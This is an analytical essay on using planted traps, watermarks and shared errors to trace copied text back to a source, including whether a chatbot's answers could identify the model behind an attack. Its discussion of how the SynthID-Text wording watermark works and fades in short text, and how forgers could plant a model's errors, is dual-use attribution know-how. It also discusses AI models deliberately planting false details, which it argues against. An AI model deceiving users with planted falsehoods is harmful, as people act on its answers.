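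Polk's traps may have made the copying look more extensive than it was. An imaginary street looks like an omission to anyone checking a new directory against Polk's, so a supervisor filling gaps will come across the traps without copying most of the true entries. A dyer who asked a chatbot about a single step could pick up a trap in the same way, and the match would be evidence about that step only.

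The rival also suggested that Polk might have persuaded one of the house-to-house workers to slip the false names into the new directory. The judge didn't accept this, but it is a fair worry about traps in general, because whoever sets a trap is well placed to fake a match.

Map-makers have a particular need for traps because accurate maps of the same place agree, so even a professional usually can't tell where a map's information came from by looking at it. Alexandria Drafting Company (ADC) had about 200 traps in its maps of the Philadelphia region, mostly short dead-end streets. In *Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Amsterdam* (1997), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania counted 81 appearances of these traps in five products from a competitor, Franklin Maps, with some traps appearing in more than one product. Franklin's owner admitted that copying must have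 occurred, and a former employee, Kenneth Easterday, described doing it.

ADC also lost. Copyright protects original expression but not facts, and the judge counted an invented street as a "false fact", which anyone may copy, if the map presents it as real. Kett, in *As a Matter of Fact*, calls this reasoning factual estoppel, meaning that a publisher who presents something as true can't later claim copyright in it as fiction. Without this rule, nobody could safely repeat a fact from a reference book, because the publisher might have invented it. The only original element Franklin had copied was the order of one list of 18 street names, which the judge thought too minor to matter.

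The ADC case also contains rare evidence about which traps survive checking. Easterday led the work on Franklin's 1993 atlas, and more than a fifth of its information came from ADC. Easterday believed it was safe to copy a street after confirming it in another source or driving there to see it. Only four traps got into that atlas, but the 1995 update had 29. Franklin's owner blamed the extra 25 on sloppy work.

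But Easterday, who later went to work for ADC, also listed 802 places where the 1993 atlas matched ADC's alignment of a road or position of a symbol. When draughtsmen trace a street by hand they tilt it slightly one way or the other, and two of them are unlikely to produce the same tilt. A person who drives out to check a street will notice if it doesn't exist, but not if the map has it a few degrees off. (Easterday was counting for the plaintiff, and some of the 802 may have been coincidences.)

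In the best-known of these disputes, the copying was hardly in question. Feist Publications asked to license the listings in Rural Telephone Service's directory and took them anyway when Rural refused. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Feist* (1991), 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had inserted to detect copying. Rural won in the lower courts. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Supreme Court then decided 9–0 that the names, towns and telephone numbers were not original to Rural and so had no copyright protection.

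Fred Worth, who compiled trivia encyclopedias, invented the first name Philip for the television detective Columbo. Trivia Hall of Fame's *Secret Stuff* recounts that the name later appeared as an answer in the board game Trivial Pursuit, and that Worth sued for $300 million in October 1984. The game's makers admitted using Worth's work, along with many other people's. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1987) upheld the decision against Worth. The Los Angeles Times' *Infringement Is Not a Trivial Pursuit* (1987) explains that nobody can own facts, and that the game had not copied Worth's arrangement of them.

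According to another page of Trivia Hall of Fame's *Secret Stuff*, about five of Worth's accidental errors also reached the game. Those would have been weaker evidence than "Philip", because another writer might have made the same mistakes independently, or Worth might have picked them up from another writer. Few people working independently of Worth would have felt the need to guess a name, though one who did might well have chosen "Philip", which is common enough.

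### A pattern of apostrophes

Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, set a trap that contained no false statements. It suspected that Google was displaying its transcriptions in boxes above the search results. In August 2016, Genius began making the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes of certain songs curly and the rest straight. If the straight apostrophes are read as dots and the curly ones as dashes, the pattern spells "REDHANDED" in Morse code.

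According to the complaint in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (Second Circuit, 2022), Genius put the pattern into the lyrics of 301 new songs between October and December 2018. Google displayed lyrics for 271 of those songs, and 116 of the 271 (43%) had the pattern.

The message takes up 22 apostrophes. If an unrelated transcriber tossed a coin to choose the shape of each one, the chance of producing the pattern would be 1 in 2^22, or about 1 in 4.2 million. Among 271 songs, we would expect 0.00006 matches by coincidence. Most real transcribers would use one shape throughout, which makes the mixture even less likely to occur by accident.

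Because Genius knew which songs it had marked, it could also estimate how often copying occurred, which no one can do from a single notebook. The estimate is a minimum, because although the other 155 songs may have come from somewhere else, they may also have come from Genius through software that tidied up the punctuation, removing the marks.

In June 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported on the dispute, and the pattern disappeared from Google's boxes. Genius then made a second mark out of two kinds of space that look identical on a screen, kept it secret, and put both marks into one group of songs. In many cases the secret mark appeared on Google and the published one did not. Genius took this as a sign of deliberate concealment. A routine clean-up of apostrophes would have had the same effect, though the timing would then be quite a coincidence. Google said the examples Genius had sent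 came from a supplier, LyricFind, which denied taking lyrics from Genius.

No court tested any of this at trial. Music publishers usually own the rights in song lyrics, so Genius sued for breach of its website's terms and for unfair competition. The appeal judges assumed Genius's allegations were true but still ruled against it, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims of this kind.

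The plaintiffs lost these cases over who can own a fact, how much copying is too much, and which law applies. The traps were still good evidence that copying happened, which is what a detective needs to know after an attack.

### How courts combine access with similarity

Defendants seldom confess to copying, so US courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and the similarity between the two works. *Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022) defends a rule that lets strong evidence of one make up for weak evidence of the other. Someone who has heard a song fifty times is more likely to have copied it than someone who has heard it once, so a court can accept a looser resemblance. If the resemblance is so striking that it rules out independent creation, the court can infer access from the resemblance alone. But if the two songs have nothing in common, the court can't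 infer copying, however often the defendant heard the original.

The federal appeals court for the western states abandoned this rule in 2020, in a case about the band Led Zeppelin. Balganesh and Menell think the judges were responding to a real confusion but drew the wrong conclusion. Some earlier courts had used strong evidence of access to lower a different threshold, the amount of similarity that makes copying unlawful. That was a mistake, because hearing a song more often doesn't make a given resemblance more unlawful. But it is no reason to stop using access to decide whether any copying took place.

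The arithmetic of the previous section supports Balganesh and Menell. Evidence of access raises the starting odds, and similarity supplies the likelihood ratio. To reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of copying, a detective needs a ratio of only 10 if the starting odds are even, but almost 10,000 if they are 1 to 999. (Balganesh and Menell describe the likelihood ratio in words as the probability of copying given the evidence, which is the transposed conditional. The formula they print has it the right way round.)

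Access to a popular chatbot is very weak evidence of copying by itself, because so many people have it. Billing records showing that the dyer used the chatbot for three hours the night before the notebook entry would be stronger evidence, closer to the fifty hearings.

When someone copies a good trap, the resemblance is almost striking enough to make separate proof of access unnecessary. In Polk's case, the judge agreed that the 14 false names were enough to require the rival to answer the charge of copying, which it did by showing that it had copied little else.

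### The town that came to exist

A false entry planted as a trap can later become true. In the 1930s Otto G. Lindberg, director of the map company General Drafting, and his assistant, Ernest Alpers, mixed their initials to name an imaginary town, "Agloe", which they placed on a dirt road in New York State. NPR Illinois (2014) reports that Agloe appeared in the same place on a Rand McNally map a few years later, and Lindberg thought Rand McNally had copied his map.

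Rand McNally defended itself by saying that the county clerk's office had supplied the name, according to Atlas Obscura's *Agloe, New York*. Somebody had gone to the spot with General Drafting's map, found nothing there, and opened the Agloe General Store. At its largest, Agloe had a petrol station, the store and two houses.

The accounts don't fit together well. Atlas Obscura dates the store to the early 1950s, which seems too late to explain a map from a few years after the 1930s. *Agloe, New York*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, mentions an earlier business, Agloe Lodge Farms, which dates from 1930 and bought a fishing lodge in the area. The family that sold it the land for $1 suspected that the company was a front for Rand McNally. If so, the copyist had created an innocent source for the name.

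Whatever the order of events, Lindberg could no longer assume Agloe was imaginary once the name was on a shop and in the county's records. Another map-maker could then learn the name without seeing General Drafting's map, so a match was much weaker evidence of copying, even though the shopkeeper had taken the name from that map. Anyone who relies on a trap therefore has to track where it has spread since it was planted.

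Invented words can spread in the same way. The second edition of the *New Oxford American Dictionary*, from 2005, included "esquivalience", a made-up noun for the wilful avoidance of one's official duties. Kett writes that after rumours of a fake entry under E, an investigator went through all 3,128 entries for that letter and sent six suspects to nine lexicographers, seven of whom identified the fake. The word also appeared in other reference works, including Dictionary.com, so even a trap that most experts can recognise may catch people who copy without reading closely.

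### Three ways to mark a chatbot's answers

An AI developer could borrow any of these methods:

| Mark | What it might look like in a dyeing recipe | What a match would point to |
|---|---|---|
| False content | An invented fixing salt | The model |
| A pattern in the wording | "Simmer" slightly more often than "heat gently" | Any system using the developer's secret key |
| A different version for each user | A 40-minute soak for one user, 45 minutes for another | One account |

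Suppose a company has its chatbot list Corvane powder in every recipe for red cotton. The stability of the mistake is then 1 by design, and the company can choose a name that no earlier page contains. But it can't make users keep the name or stop them from posting the recipe where others will find it. If four users in five write the name into a first draft, and the name also reaches one in 1,000 notebooks from other sources, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 800. If only one user in twenty keeps it in a final recipe, the ratio falls to about 51.

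Users would drop the powder, as they do Brenvale salt, because no shop sells it. Map-makers avoid this problem by planting traps where hardly anyone needs to go. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can you spot a town that isn't?* gives examples such as a fake street name or a slightly altered bend in a road, neither of which would make a motorist get lost. The equivalent in a recipe is a false detail that doesn't affect the cloth, like the name "Tarrow method".

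A model's output can also be watermarked with a pattern in its wording, which requires no false statements. The best-known system is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2024 and has used in Gemini. At most points in a sentence, several words would do. SynthID-Text draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. A secret key, combined with the last few words, determines which candidate wins each round, and the overall winner goes into the answer. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether a passage has more winning words than chance would produce. Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini answers with and without the watermark, and users rated the two about equally.

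A simplified example shows how much text the check needs. Suppose the key favours half of the possible words at each point. Ordinary writing would use a favoured word 50% of the time, and watermarked writing perhaps 65%. A watermarked recipe with 200 such choices would have about 130 favoured words instead of 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. If the dyer condenses the recipe into a few lines and only 20 of the chatbot's choices survive, we would expect 13 favoured words instead of 10, which would happen by chance about one time in eight.

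In practice, the position is worse for a notebook, because the key works on each word together with the words before it, so a surviving word is little use without its neighbours. Recipes also leave less room for a pattern than essays do, since "two spoonfuls" has no synonym that leaves the recipe unchanged. A wording watermark works better in a file pasted from a chatbot than on a handwritten page. The same is true of Genius's apostrophes, which nobody would reproduce with a pen.

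Where enough of the text survives, though, the watermark would distinguish a chatbot from its rivals better than an invented salt does, because rival chatbots may invent the same salt but don't have the same key. The watermark also has little downside for users. Its main limitation is that a company can add it only to text that its own software generates, so answers from downloaded models will often lack it.

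People who hunt for leaks have long given each reader a slightly different copy of a memo and waited to see which one reached the newspapers. A chatbot could similarly vary details that don't affect the result, such as whether a dye recipe gives a soaking time of 40 or 45 minutes. If both times work, a dyer who tests the recipe has no reason to change the number, just as Easterday had no reason to straighten a tilted street. Such a variation may be the most likely of the three marks to survive in a practical method.

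Each either/or choice doubles the number of possible versions, so 24 choices are enough to give each of 10 million users a different one. But most of those choices have to survive in the notebook to narrow it down to one user. If 12 of the 24 survive, about 2,400 users' versions would match the notebook. If five survive, more than 300,000 would.

Such a mark could at best connect a text with one user's session, which neither of the others can do. It would identify an account rather than a person, and the company would need a way to work out later which user received which version. If the company is willing to keep that information, it could keep the answers themselves, which are better evidence. Anyone able to trace an attacker through such a mark could also trace a journalist's source or a patient.

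Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer plants false details in its model's answers, because a trap is most useful while it is secret. Traps that publishers set for AI companies are easier to discuss openly. A student post for the UBC Allard School of Law concludes that planted errors probably wouldn't help Encyclopaedia Britannica in its lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, because courts give false facts no more protection than true ones. The errors might still show that Perplexity had copied.

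### Who would pay for a planted falsehood

Some publishers refuse to use traps. A Rand McNally spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that the company does not create or use fictitious places because it wants its maps to be as accurate as possible. The case against traps is much stronger for a chatbot, since people act on its answers directly. If a chatbot wrote ten million protocols a year and one in 1,000 contained a trap, 10,000 people would receive a false instruction, nearly all of them with no bad intentions. A dyer might only lose an afternoon, but a nurse who had asked about a dose could injure someone.

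The falsehoods could also spread to other chatbots, as unplanned mistakes do. More people would then believe them, and investigators could no longer use them to tell which model an attacker had copied from.

Planting falsehoods would be hard to reconcile with the rules that developers publish for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and OpenAI's Model Spec also says its models should not mislead users. A company could disclose that some answers contain traps without saying which, but that would cast doubt on every other answer. Kett's article has this problem on a small scale. Kett tells readers that it contains one fake fact, so a careful reader has to check everything in it elsewhere, including the story about the nine lexicographers.

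Restricting the traps to answers about dangerous subjects would still put legitimate users at risk, because safety officers, doctors and students ask about those subjects too, and a false detail there is especially likely to hurt someone. A company that can recognise a dangerous request well enough to plant a trap can also refuse the request and keep a record of it. An answer with nine correct steps and one false one would still give an attacker the nine correct steps.

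That alternative isn't available for models that people download, because the developer sees neither the request nor the answer. A trap might help there, but the developer would have to train the false detail into the model itself, and everyone who downloaded it would get the falsehood too.

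## Making the comparison fit for an investigation or a court

The nearest precedent for tracing a biological attack through shared errors is the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which were sent to American news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died. The FBI spent years trying to trace the bacteria through mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, and faced much the same difficulties a detective would have with "Brenvale salt".

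### Eight samples in a thousand

The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which a US Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had shared with others around the world, so identifying the strain narrowed the search without singling out one laboratory. But a minority of the bacteria in the letters carried unusual mutations, and the FBI's contractors developed tests for four of them. In February 2002, before anyone fully understood how useful the mutations would be, the FBI had begun gathering samples of Ames to compare with the letters. It received 1,070 samples from 20 laboratories, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The contractors screened 1,059 of them and found all four mutations in eight.

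The FBI traced all eight to one flask, RMR-1029, at the army laboratory. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who maintained the flask, had carried out the attacks alone, and it closed the case in 2010. Ivins had died in 2008, so no jury weighed the evidence.

The National Research Council, which the FBI had asked to review the science, was less sure. It agreed that the genetic results supported a link with the flask, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Even if the link was real, the anthrax in the flask was an ancestor rather than the immediate source. Similarly, text in a notebook may come from a chatbot's answer indirectly, through a forum post.

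One reason for caution was that samples from the flask did not always show all four mutations. In a later experiment, scientists took 30 samples from it, following the instructions that the laboratories had received. Sixteen samples showed all four mutations, eight showed three, five showed two, and one showed only one. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives a miss rate for each test, ranging from 0% to 43%. When the contractors first validated the tests, they saw no misses at the concentrations the tests were meant to detect. The later experiment was much closer to how the laboratories had prepared their samples.

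An examiner who measures a chatbot's stability with neat one-line requests could likewise overestimate how stable it is on the rambling question the dyer typed.

The misses mattered to the case against Ivins. A sample that Ivins submitted in April 2002, supposedly from the flask, showed none of the four mutations. The Justice Department argued that a properly prepared sample could not have missed them all, which implied that Ivins had sent something else. The National Research Council replied that 30 attempts without a complete miss still leave room for a rate of up to 9.5%. A second copy of Ivins's sample also showed nothing. If the two results were independent, that would happen by chance at most about once in 100 times. (Both copies came from the same submission, so they may not have been independent, and the chance could be higher.)

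The FBI's reference set had problems too. Of the 947 samples with clear results for all four mutations, eight matched, so the FBI's statistical consultant estimated that about 0.8% of Ames samples would match. The National Research Council rejected this figure because laboratories had been passing samples to one another for 20 years. The eight matching samples might all have come from one original culture, just as 200 web pages might be copies of five blog posts.

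Multiplying the mutations' frequencies would have misled the FBI even more. If the four mutations occurred independently, fewer than one sample in two million should have had all of them, and the repository should have contained about 0.0004 such samples instead of eight. The mutations occurred together because the samples had a common ancestor. The *Committee Evaluation of Statistical Analysis Report*, an appendix to the National Academies' review, addresses another potentially misleading figure, that seven of the eight matches came from the army laboratory. Since 63% of all the samples came from there, the chance of at least seven of the eight matches doing so at random was about one in seven.

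The reviewers also thought the FBI had not properly explored whether the same mutations could have arisen separately in different laboratories, which manuscript editors would call polygenesis. In most cases the FBI had asked laboratories to choose and send their own samples, so the culprit could have helped decide what investigators received. An AI company that retests its own model after an attack would similarly have a stake in the result.

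### A comparison that could come out either way

The FBI sought formal statistical help only after it had finished testing the repository, too late to change how the samples were collected. Investigators comparing a notebook with a chatbot can plan the whole comparison before they start. GAO lists steps for validating a forensic test that also suit this problem: setting the criteria for success in advance, including samples whose answers are known, having an independent group run the test, and measuring the uncertainty. A sound procedure for the dyer's notebook might run as follows.

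1. *List the suspect errors before questioning any model.* Someone reads the notebook, writes down every apparent mistake, and dates and seals the list, so that nobody can add to it after seeing a chatbot's answers.
2. *Have specialists confirm the errors.* Two experienced dyers check the list separately, without seeing any chatbot's answers. They strike out anything that is merely an unusual but workable way to dye cloth.
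3. *Preserve the model.* The company keeps the version that the dyer could have used, together with its hidden instructions and settings. Investigators collect the answers themselves, or watch the company do it. The person writing the prompts should not see the list of errors, which removes the risk of suggesting one to the chatbot.
4. *Add decoys.* The collection includes recipes from rival chatbots and from people who used none. It also includes other dyers' notebooks, some of them copied from a known source.
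5. *Keep the examiners blind.* A coordinator numbers every document and holds the key. The examiner doesn't know which notebook belongs to the suspect or which recipes came from the suspected chatbot. The coordinator can also slip a few errors from unrelated notebooks into the list, and an examiner who finds matches for those as well is being too generous.
6. *Report the misses as well as the matches.* The final account covers every error on the list, every model and every refusal.

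The anthrax case shows why the last step should extend to unclear results. The FBI's statistical analysis left out 112 samples because at least one test on each had no definite result. Four of those samples were positive for the other three mutations.

Decoys let investigators measure how often the examiners are wrong, which matters in court. If the examiners receive 20 notebooks unrelated to the suspected chatbot and attribute none of them to it, the true rate of false attribution could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would have to examine about 300 unrelated notebooks without any false attributions. That is a lot of work, but it needs doing only once for a given procedure and can start before any attack occurs.

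### When the question is itself dangerous

Anyone can ask a chatbot 400 times how to dye cotton. After a chemical or biological attack, the equivalent test would mean asking a model 400 times how to make a weapon and keeping every answer, and some of those answers might be better than the suspect's notes. The reference set of dangerous methods would be just as sensitive, as would the specialists' explanations of the errors, which could show readers how to correct them.

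Examiners will also have few answers to study if the preserved model refuses most of the requests. A developer could remove the safeguards for the test, but the suspect didn't use that version, and the change might affect which mistakes the model makes. Examiners would have to show that it doesn't, presumably by comparing the two versions on harmless requests that both will answer.

Only a small group of people with security clearance could do this work, and only on machines cut off from the internet. Researchers who try to use an engineered organism's DNA to identify its designer have the same problem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* argues for collecting data from the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. It concedes that such a collection would be a security risk, and that government agencies may have to take over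 the research from academics and do it out of public view.

Outsiders would then have to take much of the result on trust. Even the National Research Council, which received more than 9,000 pages of documents about the anthrax investigation, did not see everything. Late in its study, officials told it that some relevant information was classified. It published its report without that information and recommended a separate review.

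Investigators could let outsiders check part of the process. They could publish the procedure and the counts but replace each error with a number. Readers would then learn, for example, that error 4 appeared in 31 of 400 answers, but not what error 4 is. A cleared expert working for the defence could repeat the test. The examiners could also run the whole procedure publicly on a harmless subject such as dyeing. That would show how often they make false attributions, though not how often the model makes a given mistake when someone asks the dangerous question.

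### Whether outputs can identify a model at all

A theoretical objection goes deeper than secrecy. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that it can be impossible to tell which model produced a body of text, even with unlimited data. They treat each model as the set of all texts that it could produce. An observer sees texts from an unknown model one after another, until every text that the model can produce has appeared at least once. The observer succeeds if, at some point, they settle on the right model and never have to change their mind. Whether success is guaranteed depends on how many candidate models there are and whether the models differ only in how often they write each text:

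| | Models differ in what they can write | Models may differ only in how often they write it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of candidates | Always succeeds eventually | Can fail |
| Infinite number of candidates | Can fail | Can fail |

The new result covers a finite number of candidates that differ only in how often they produce each output. It is also the most relevant to chatbots, because almost any chatbot can be made to write almost anything. The proof uses two imaginary models that write only strings of the letter x. They favour different lengths, but both can write a string of any length, so no string rules out either model.

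The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the order in which the texts appear and that the observer learns only which texts are possible, not how common they are. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who received ordinary random samples might detect the difference in frequencies over time. In their example, one model writes strings of odd length half the time, and the other does so five times in six. If an observer drew 100 random strings from each model, about 50 from the first and 83 from the second would have an odd length, so the observer could quickly tell the two apart.

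Examiners can estimate how often each chatbot makes a particular error by asking it the same question many times. If one chatbot writes "Brenvale salt" in 16% of its recipes and another in one recipe out of 10,000, either could produce the name, but the first is much more likely to. The theorem rules out certainty under worst-case conditions, but it doesn't show that a match is worthless as evidence.

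The detective's main difficulty is having only one notebook, which is a very small sample from the unknown source. There may also be many candidate models. Cebrian and colleagues counted 359 known models and 112 known datasets at the start of 2025. Training each openly available model further on one of the datasets would give more than 30,000 possible variants, and that number was doubling about every six months. But most of these variants may not exist, and the detective can also rule out models that the dyer had no way of using.

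Many variants of a model will have inherited its mistakes, so an examiner may be able to say only that a recipe came from that model or one of its descendants. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), a review of how AI affects the study of disputed texts, recommends "version-aware claims" and benchmarks that researchers keep up to date. In the dyer's case, such a claim might be that the version available in March wrote "Brenvale salt" in 64 of 400 recipes, that two named rival models never did, and that nobody has tested the April version.

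The review also describes an experiment under controlled conditions in which a program distinguished computer code written by closely related models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy. However, the program could use every line of the code, while a detective may have only one odd name in a handwritten recipe.

### Somebody else's mistakes on purpose

Anyone with access to a chatbot can find some of its mistakes and copy them into a document. An attacker might do this to suggest that a company's model had helped. Someone who wanted to incriminate a dyer could write a recipe that includes "Brenvale salt" and leave it in the dyer's workshop. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns of the same tactic in genetics, where a sophisticated adversary might plant false signatures in an organism's DNA.

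An invented name is far easier to fake than a writing style. Mikros reports that GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors could still be statistically distinguished from the originals, whereas a forged mention of "Brenvale salt" is identical to a genuine one. Finding more of the chatbot's mistakes in the notebook wouldn't rule out forgery, since a forger can include as many as they like.

This likelihood ratio can't rule out that someone deliberately imitated the chatbot, because it compares copying from the chatbot only with innocent coincidence. If copying is compared with deliberate imitation instead, the ratio may be close to 1. The detective then has to look at evidence outside the text, such as the handwriting, the date of the file, who had access to the workshop, and whether the dyer bought materials that fit the recipe.

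Keeping some of a model's characteristic mistakes secret would make forgery harder, for the same reason that police hold back details of a crime to test confessions. But a forger can still discover those mistakes by querying the model. Secrecy also makes the evidence harder for the defence to challenge and for other outsiders to check.

### How much is enough

Whether a match is good enough depends on what somebody wants to do with it:

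| Use | Usual standard | What a strong match could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative lead | Worth the time to follow up | May be enough by itself |
| Intelligence judgment | A stated likelihood, with a level of confidence | One line of evidence among several |
| Civil claim | More likely than not | Could establish the source if the starting odds are fair |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Supports other evidence |

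A lead can be useful even when it is probably wrong. If a match means there is a 22% chance that the recipe came from a particular chatbot, investigators should ask the company to preserve its logs. The request takes some time and a few letters, and if the lead is right, the logs may contain the conversation itself. GAO similarly describes forensic evidence as a way to narrow the possible sources even when it can't identify one.

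Intelligence analysts have to make judgments on incomplete evidence, and in the United States they usually state separately how likely a conclusion is and how much confidence they have in its basis. "Probably this chatbot, with low confidence" would be a reasonable judgment from a single match in a small reference set. Analysts can also use classified test results that a court might never see. But a government could impose sanctions based on their judgment, and other governments would want to know why they should believe it.

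If a victim's family sued an AI company, they would have to show that the attacker's method more likely than not came from that company's model, so a 22% chance would not be enough. In most kinds of claim, they would also have to show that the model's help contributed to the harm, and the shared mistake is not evidence of that.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but the source of the method is seldom one of them. A jury could convict a poisoner without deciding which chatbot, if any, supplied the recipe. A match between the mistakes in the defendant's notebook and those in a chatbot's answers would matter more if the defendant claimed to have copied the recipe out of curiosity from an old textbook that had none of those mistakes. The match would matter most, and a false match would do the most damage, if the prosecution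 had little other evidence.

### Getting past the judge

Before an American jury hears an expert, the judge has to decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough. The federal standard comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court case from 1993, and the court extended it to other kinds of expertise in 1999. Mikros lists the factors that judges consider:

- whether anyone can test the method
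- whether experts have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people apply it
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it

A comparison of shared errors does well on the first factor, since examiners can test it on notebooks of known origin. It would do poorly on the others today. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for attributing protocols to models in this way, and no professional body has set standards for it. Editors of manuscripts have accepted the underlying reasoning for more than a century, but a judge may well decide that they are not the relevant community.

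An error rate also has to apply to writers like the person on trial. Mikros describes a study of seven AI-text detectors, one of which labelled nearly 98% of a set of English essays by Chinese students as AI-written. If the dyer writes in a second language, examiners should include other second-language writers among the decoys.

The comparison is harder to use in court if the model was tested in secret. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that a reliability hearing on an AI tool may require its owner to disclose error rates, training data and validation studies, which many owners resist. A government that had tested a model on dangerous questions would have a stronger reason to withhold the details, which the defence would have an equally strong reason to demand.

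Since 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated that whoever offers expert testimony must show that it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The judge applies the same threshold in criminal trials, so a jury may hear expert evidence that falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would apply the same reliability requirements to some AI evidence offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal and revised it for further study. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee's parent committee also declined to act in June. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at a meeting on 15 October had trouble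 separating "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

Even if the rule were in force, it probably wouldn't govern this comparison. An examiner would testify to explain the procedure, so Rule 702 would apply. Rule 702 would still apply if the examiner had used an AI program to search the recipes for errors, because the judge would then ask whether relying on the program was reasonable.

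Rule 707 would matter if prosecutors showed the jury a program's finding that the notebook matched a certain chatbot, without an examiner's testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives a similar example, a program that assesses how alike two works of art are. The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how such a system reached its result, and would require prosecutors to notify the defense in advance.

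The chatbot's recipes are a less obvious case, but the rule probably wouldn't cover them. Although they are products of AI, and a witness who told a court how to dye cotton might well count as an expert, prosecutors would offer the recipes to show what the chatbot writes, not to teach the jury how to dye cotton. Even so, without an expert, the jury would see recipes that mention Brenvale salt and wouldn't know how many others the prosecutors had left out.
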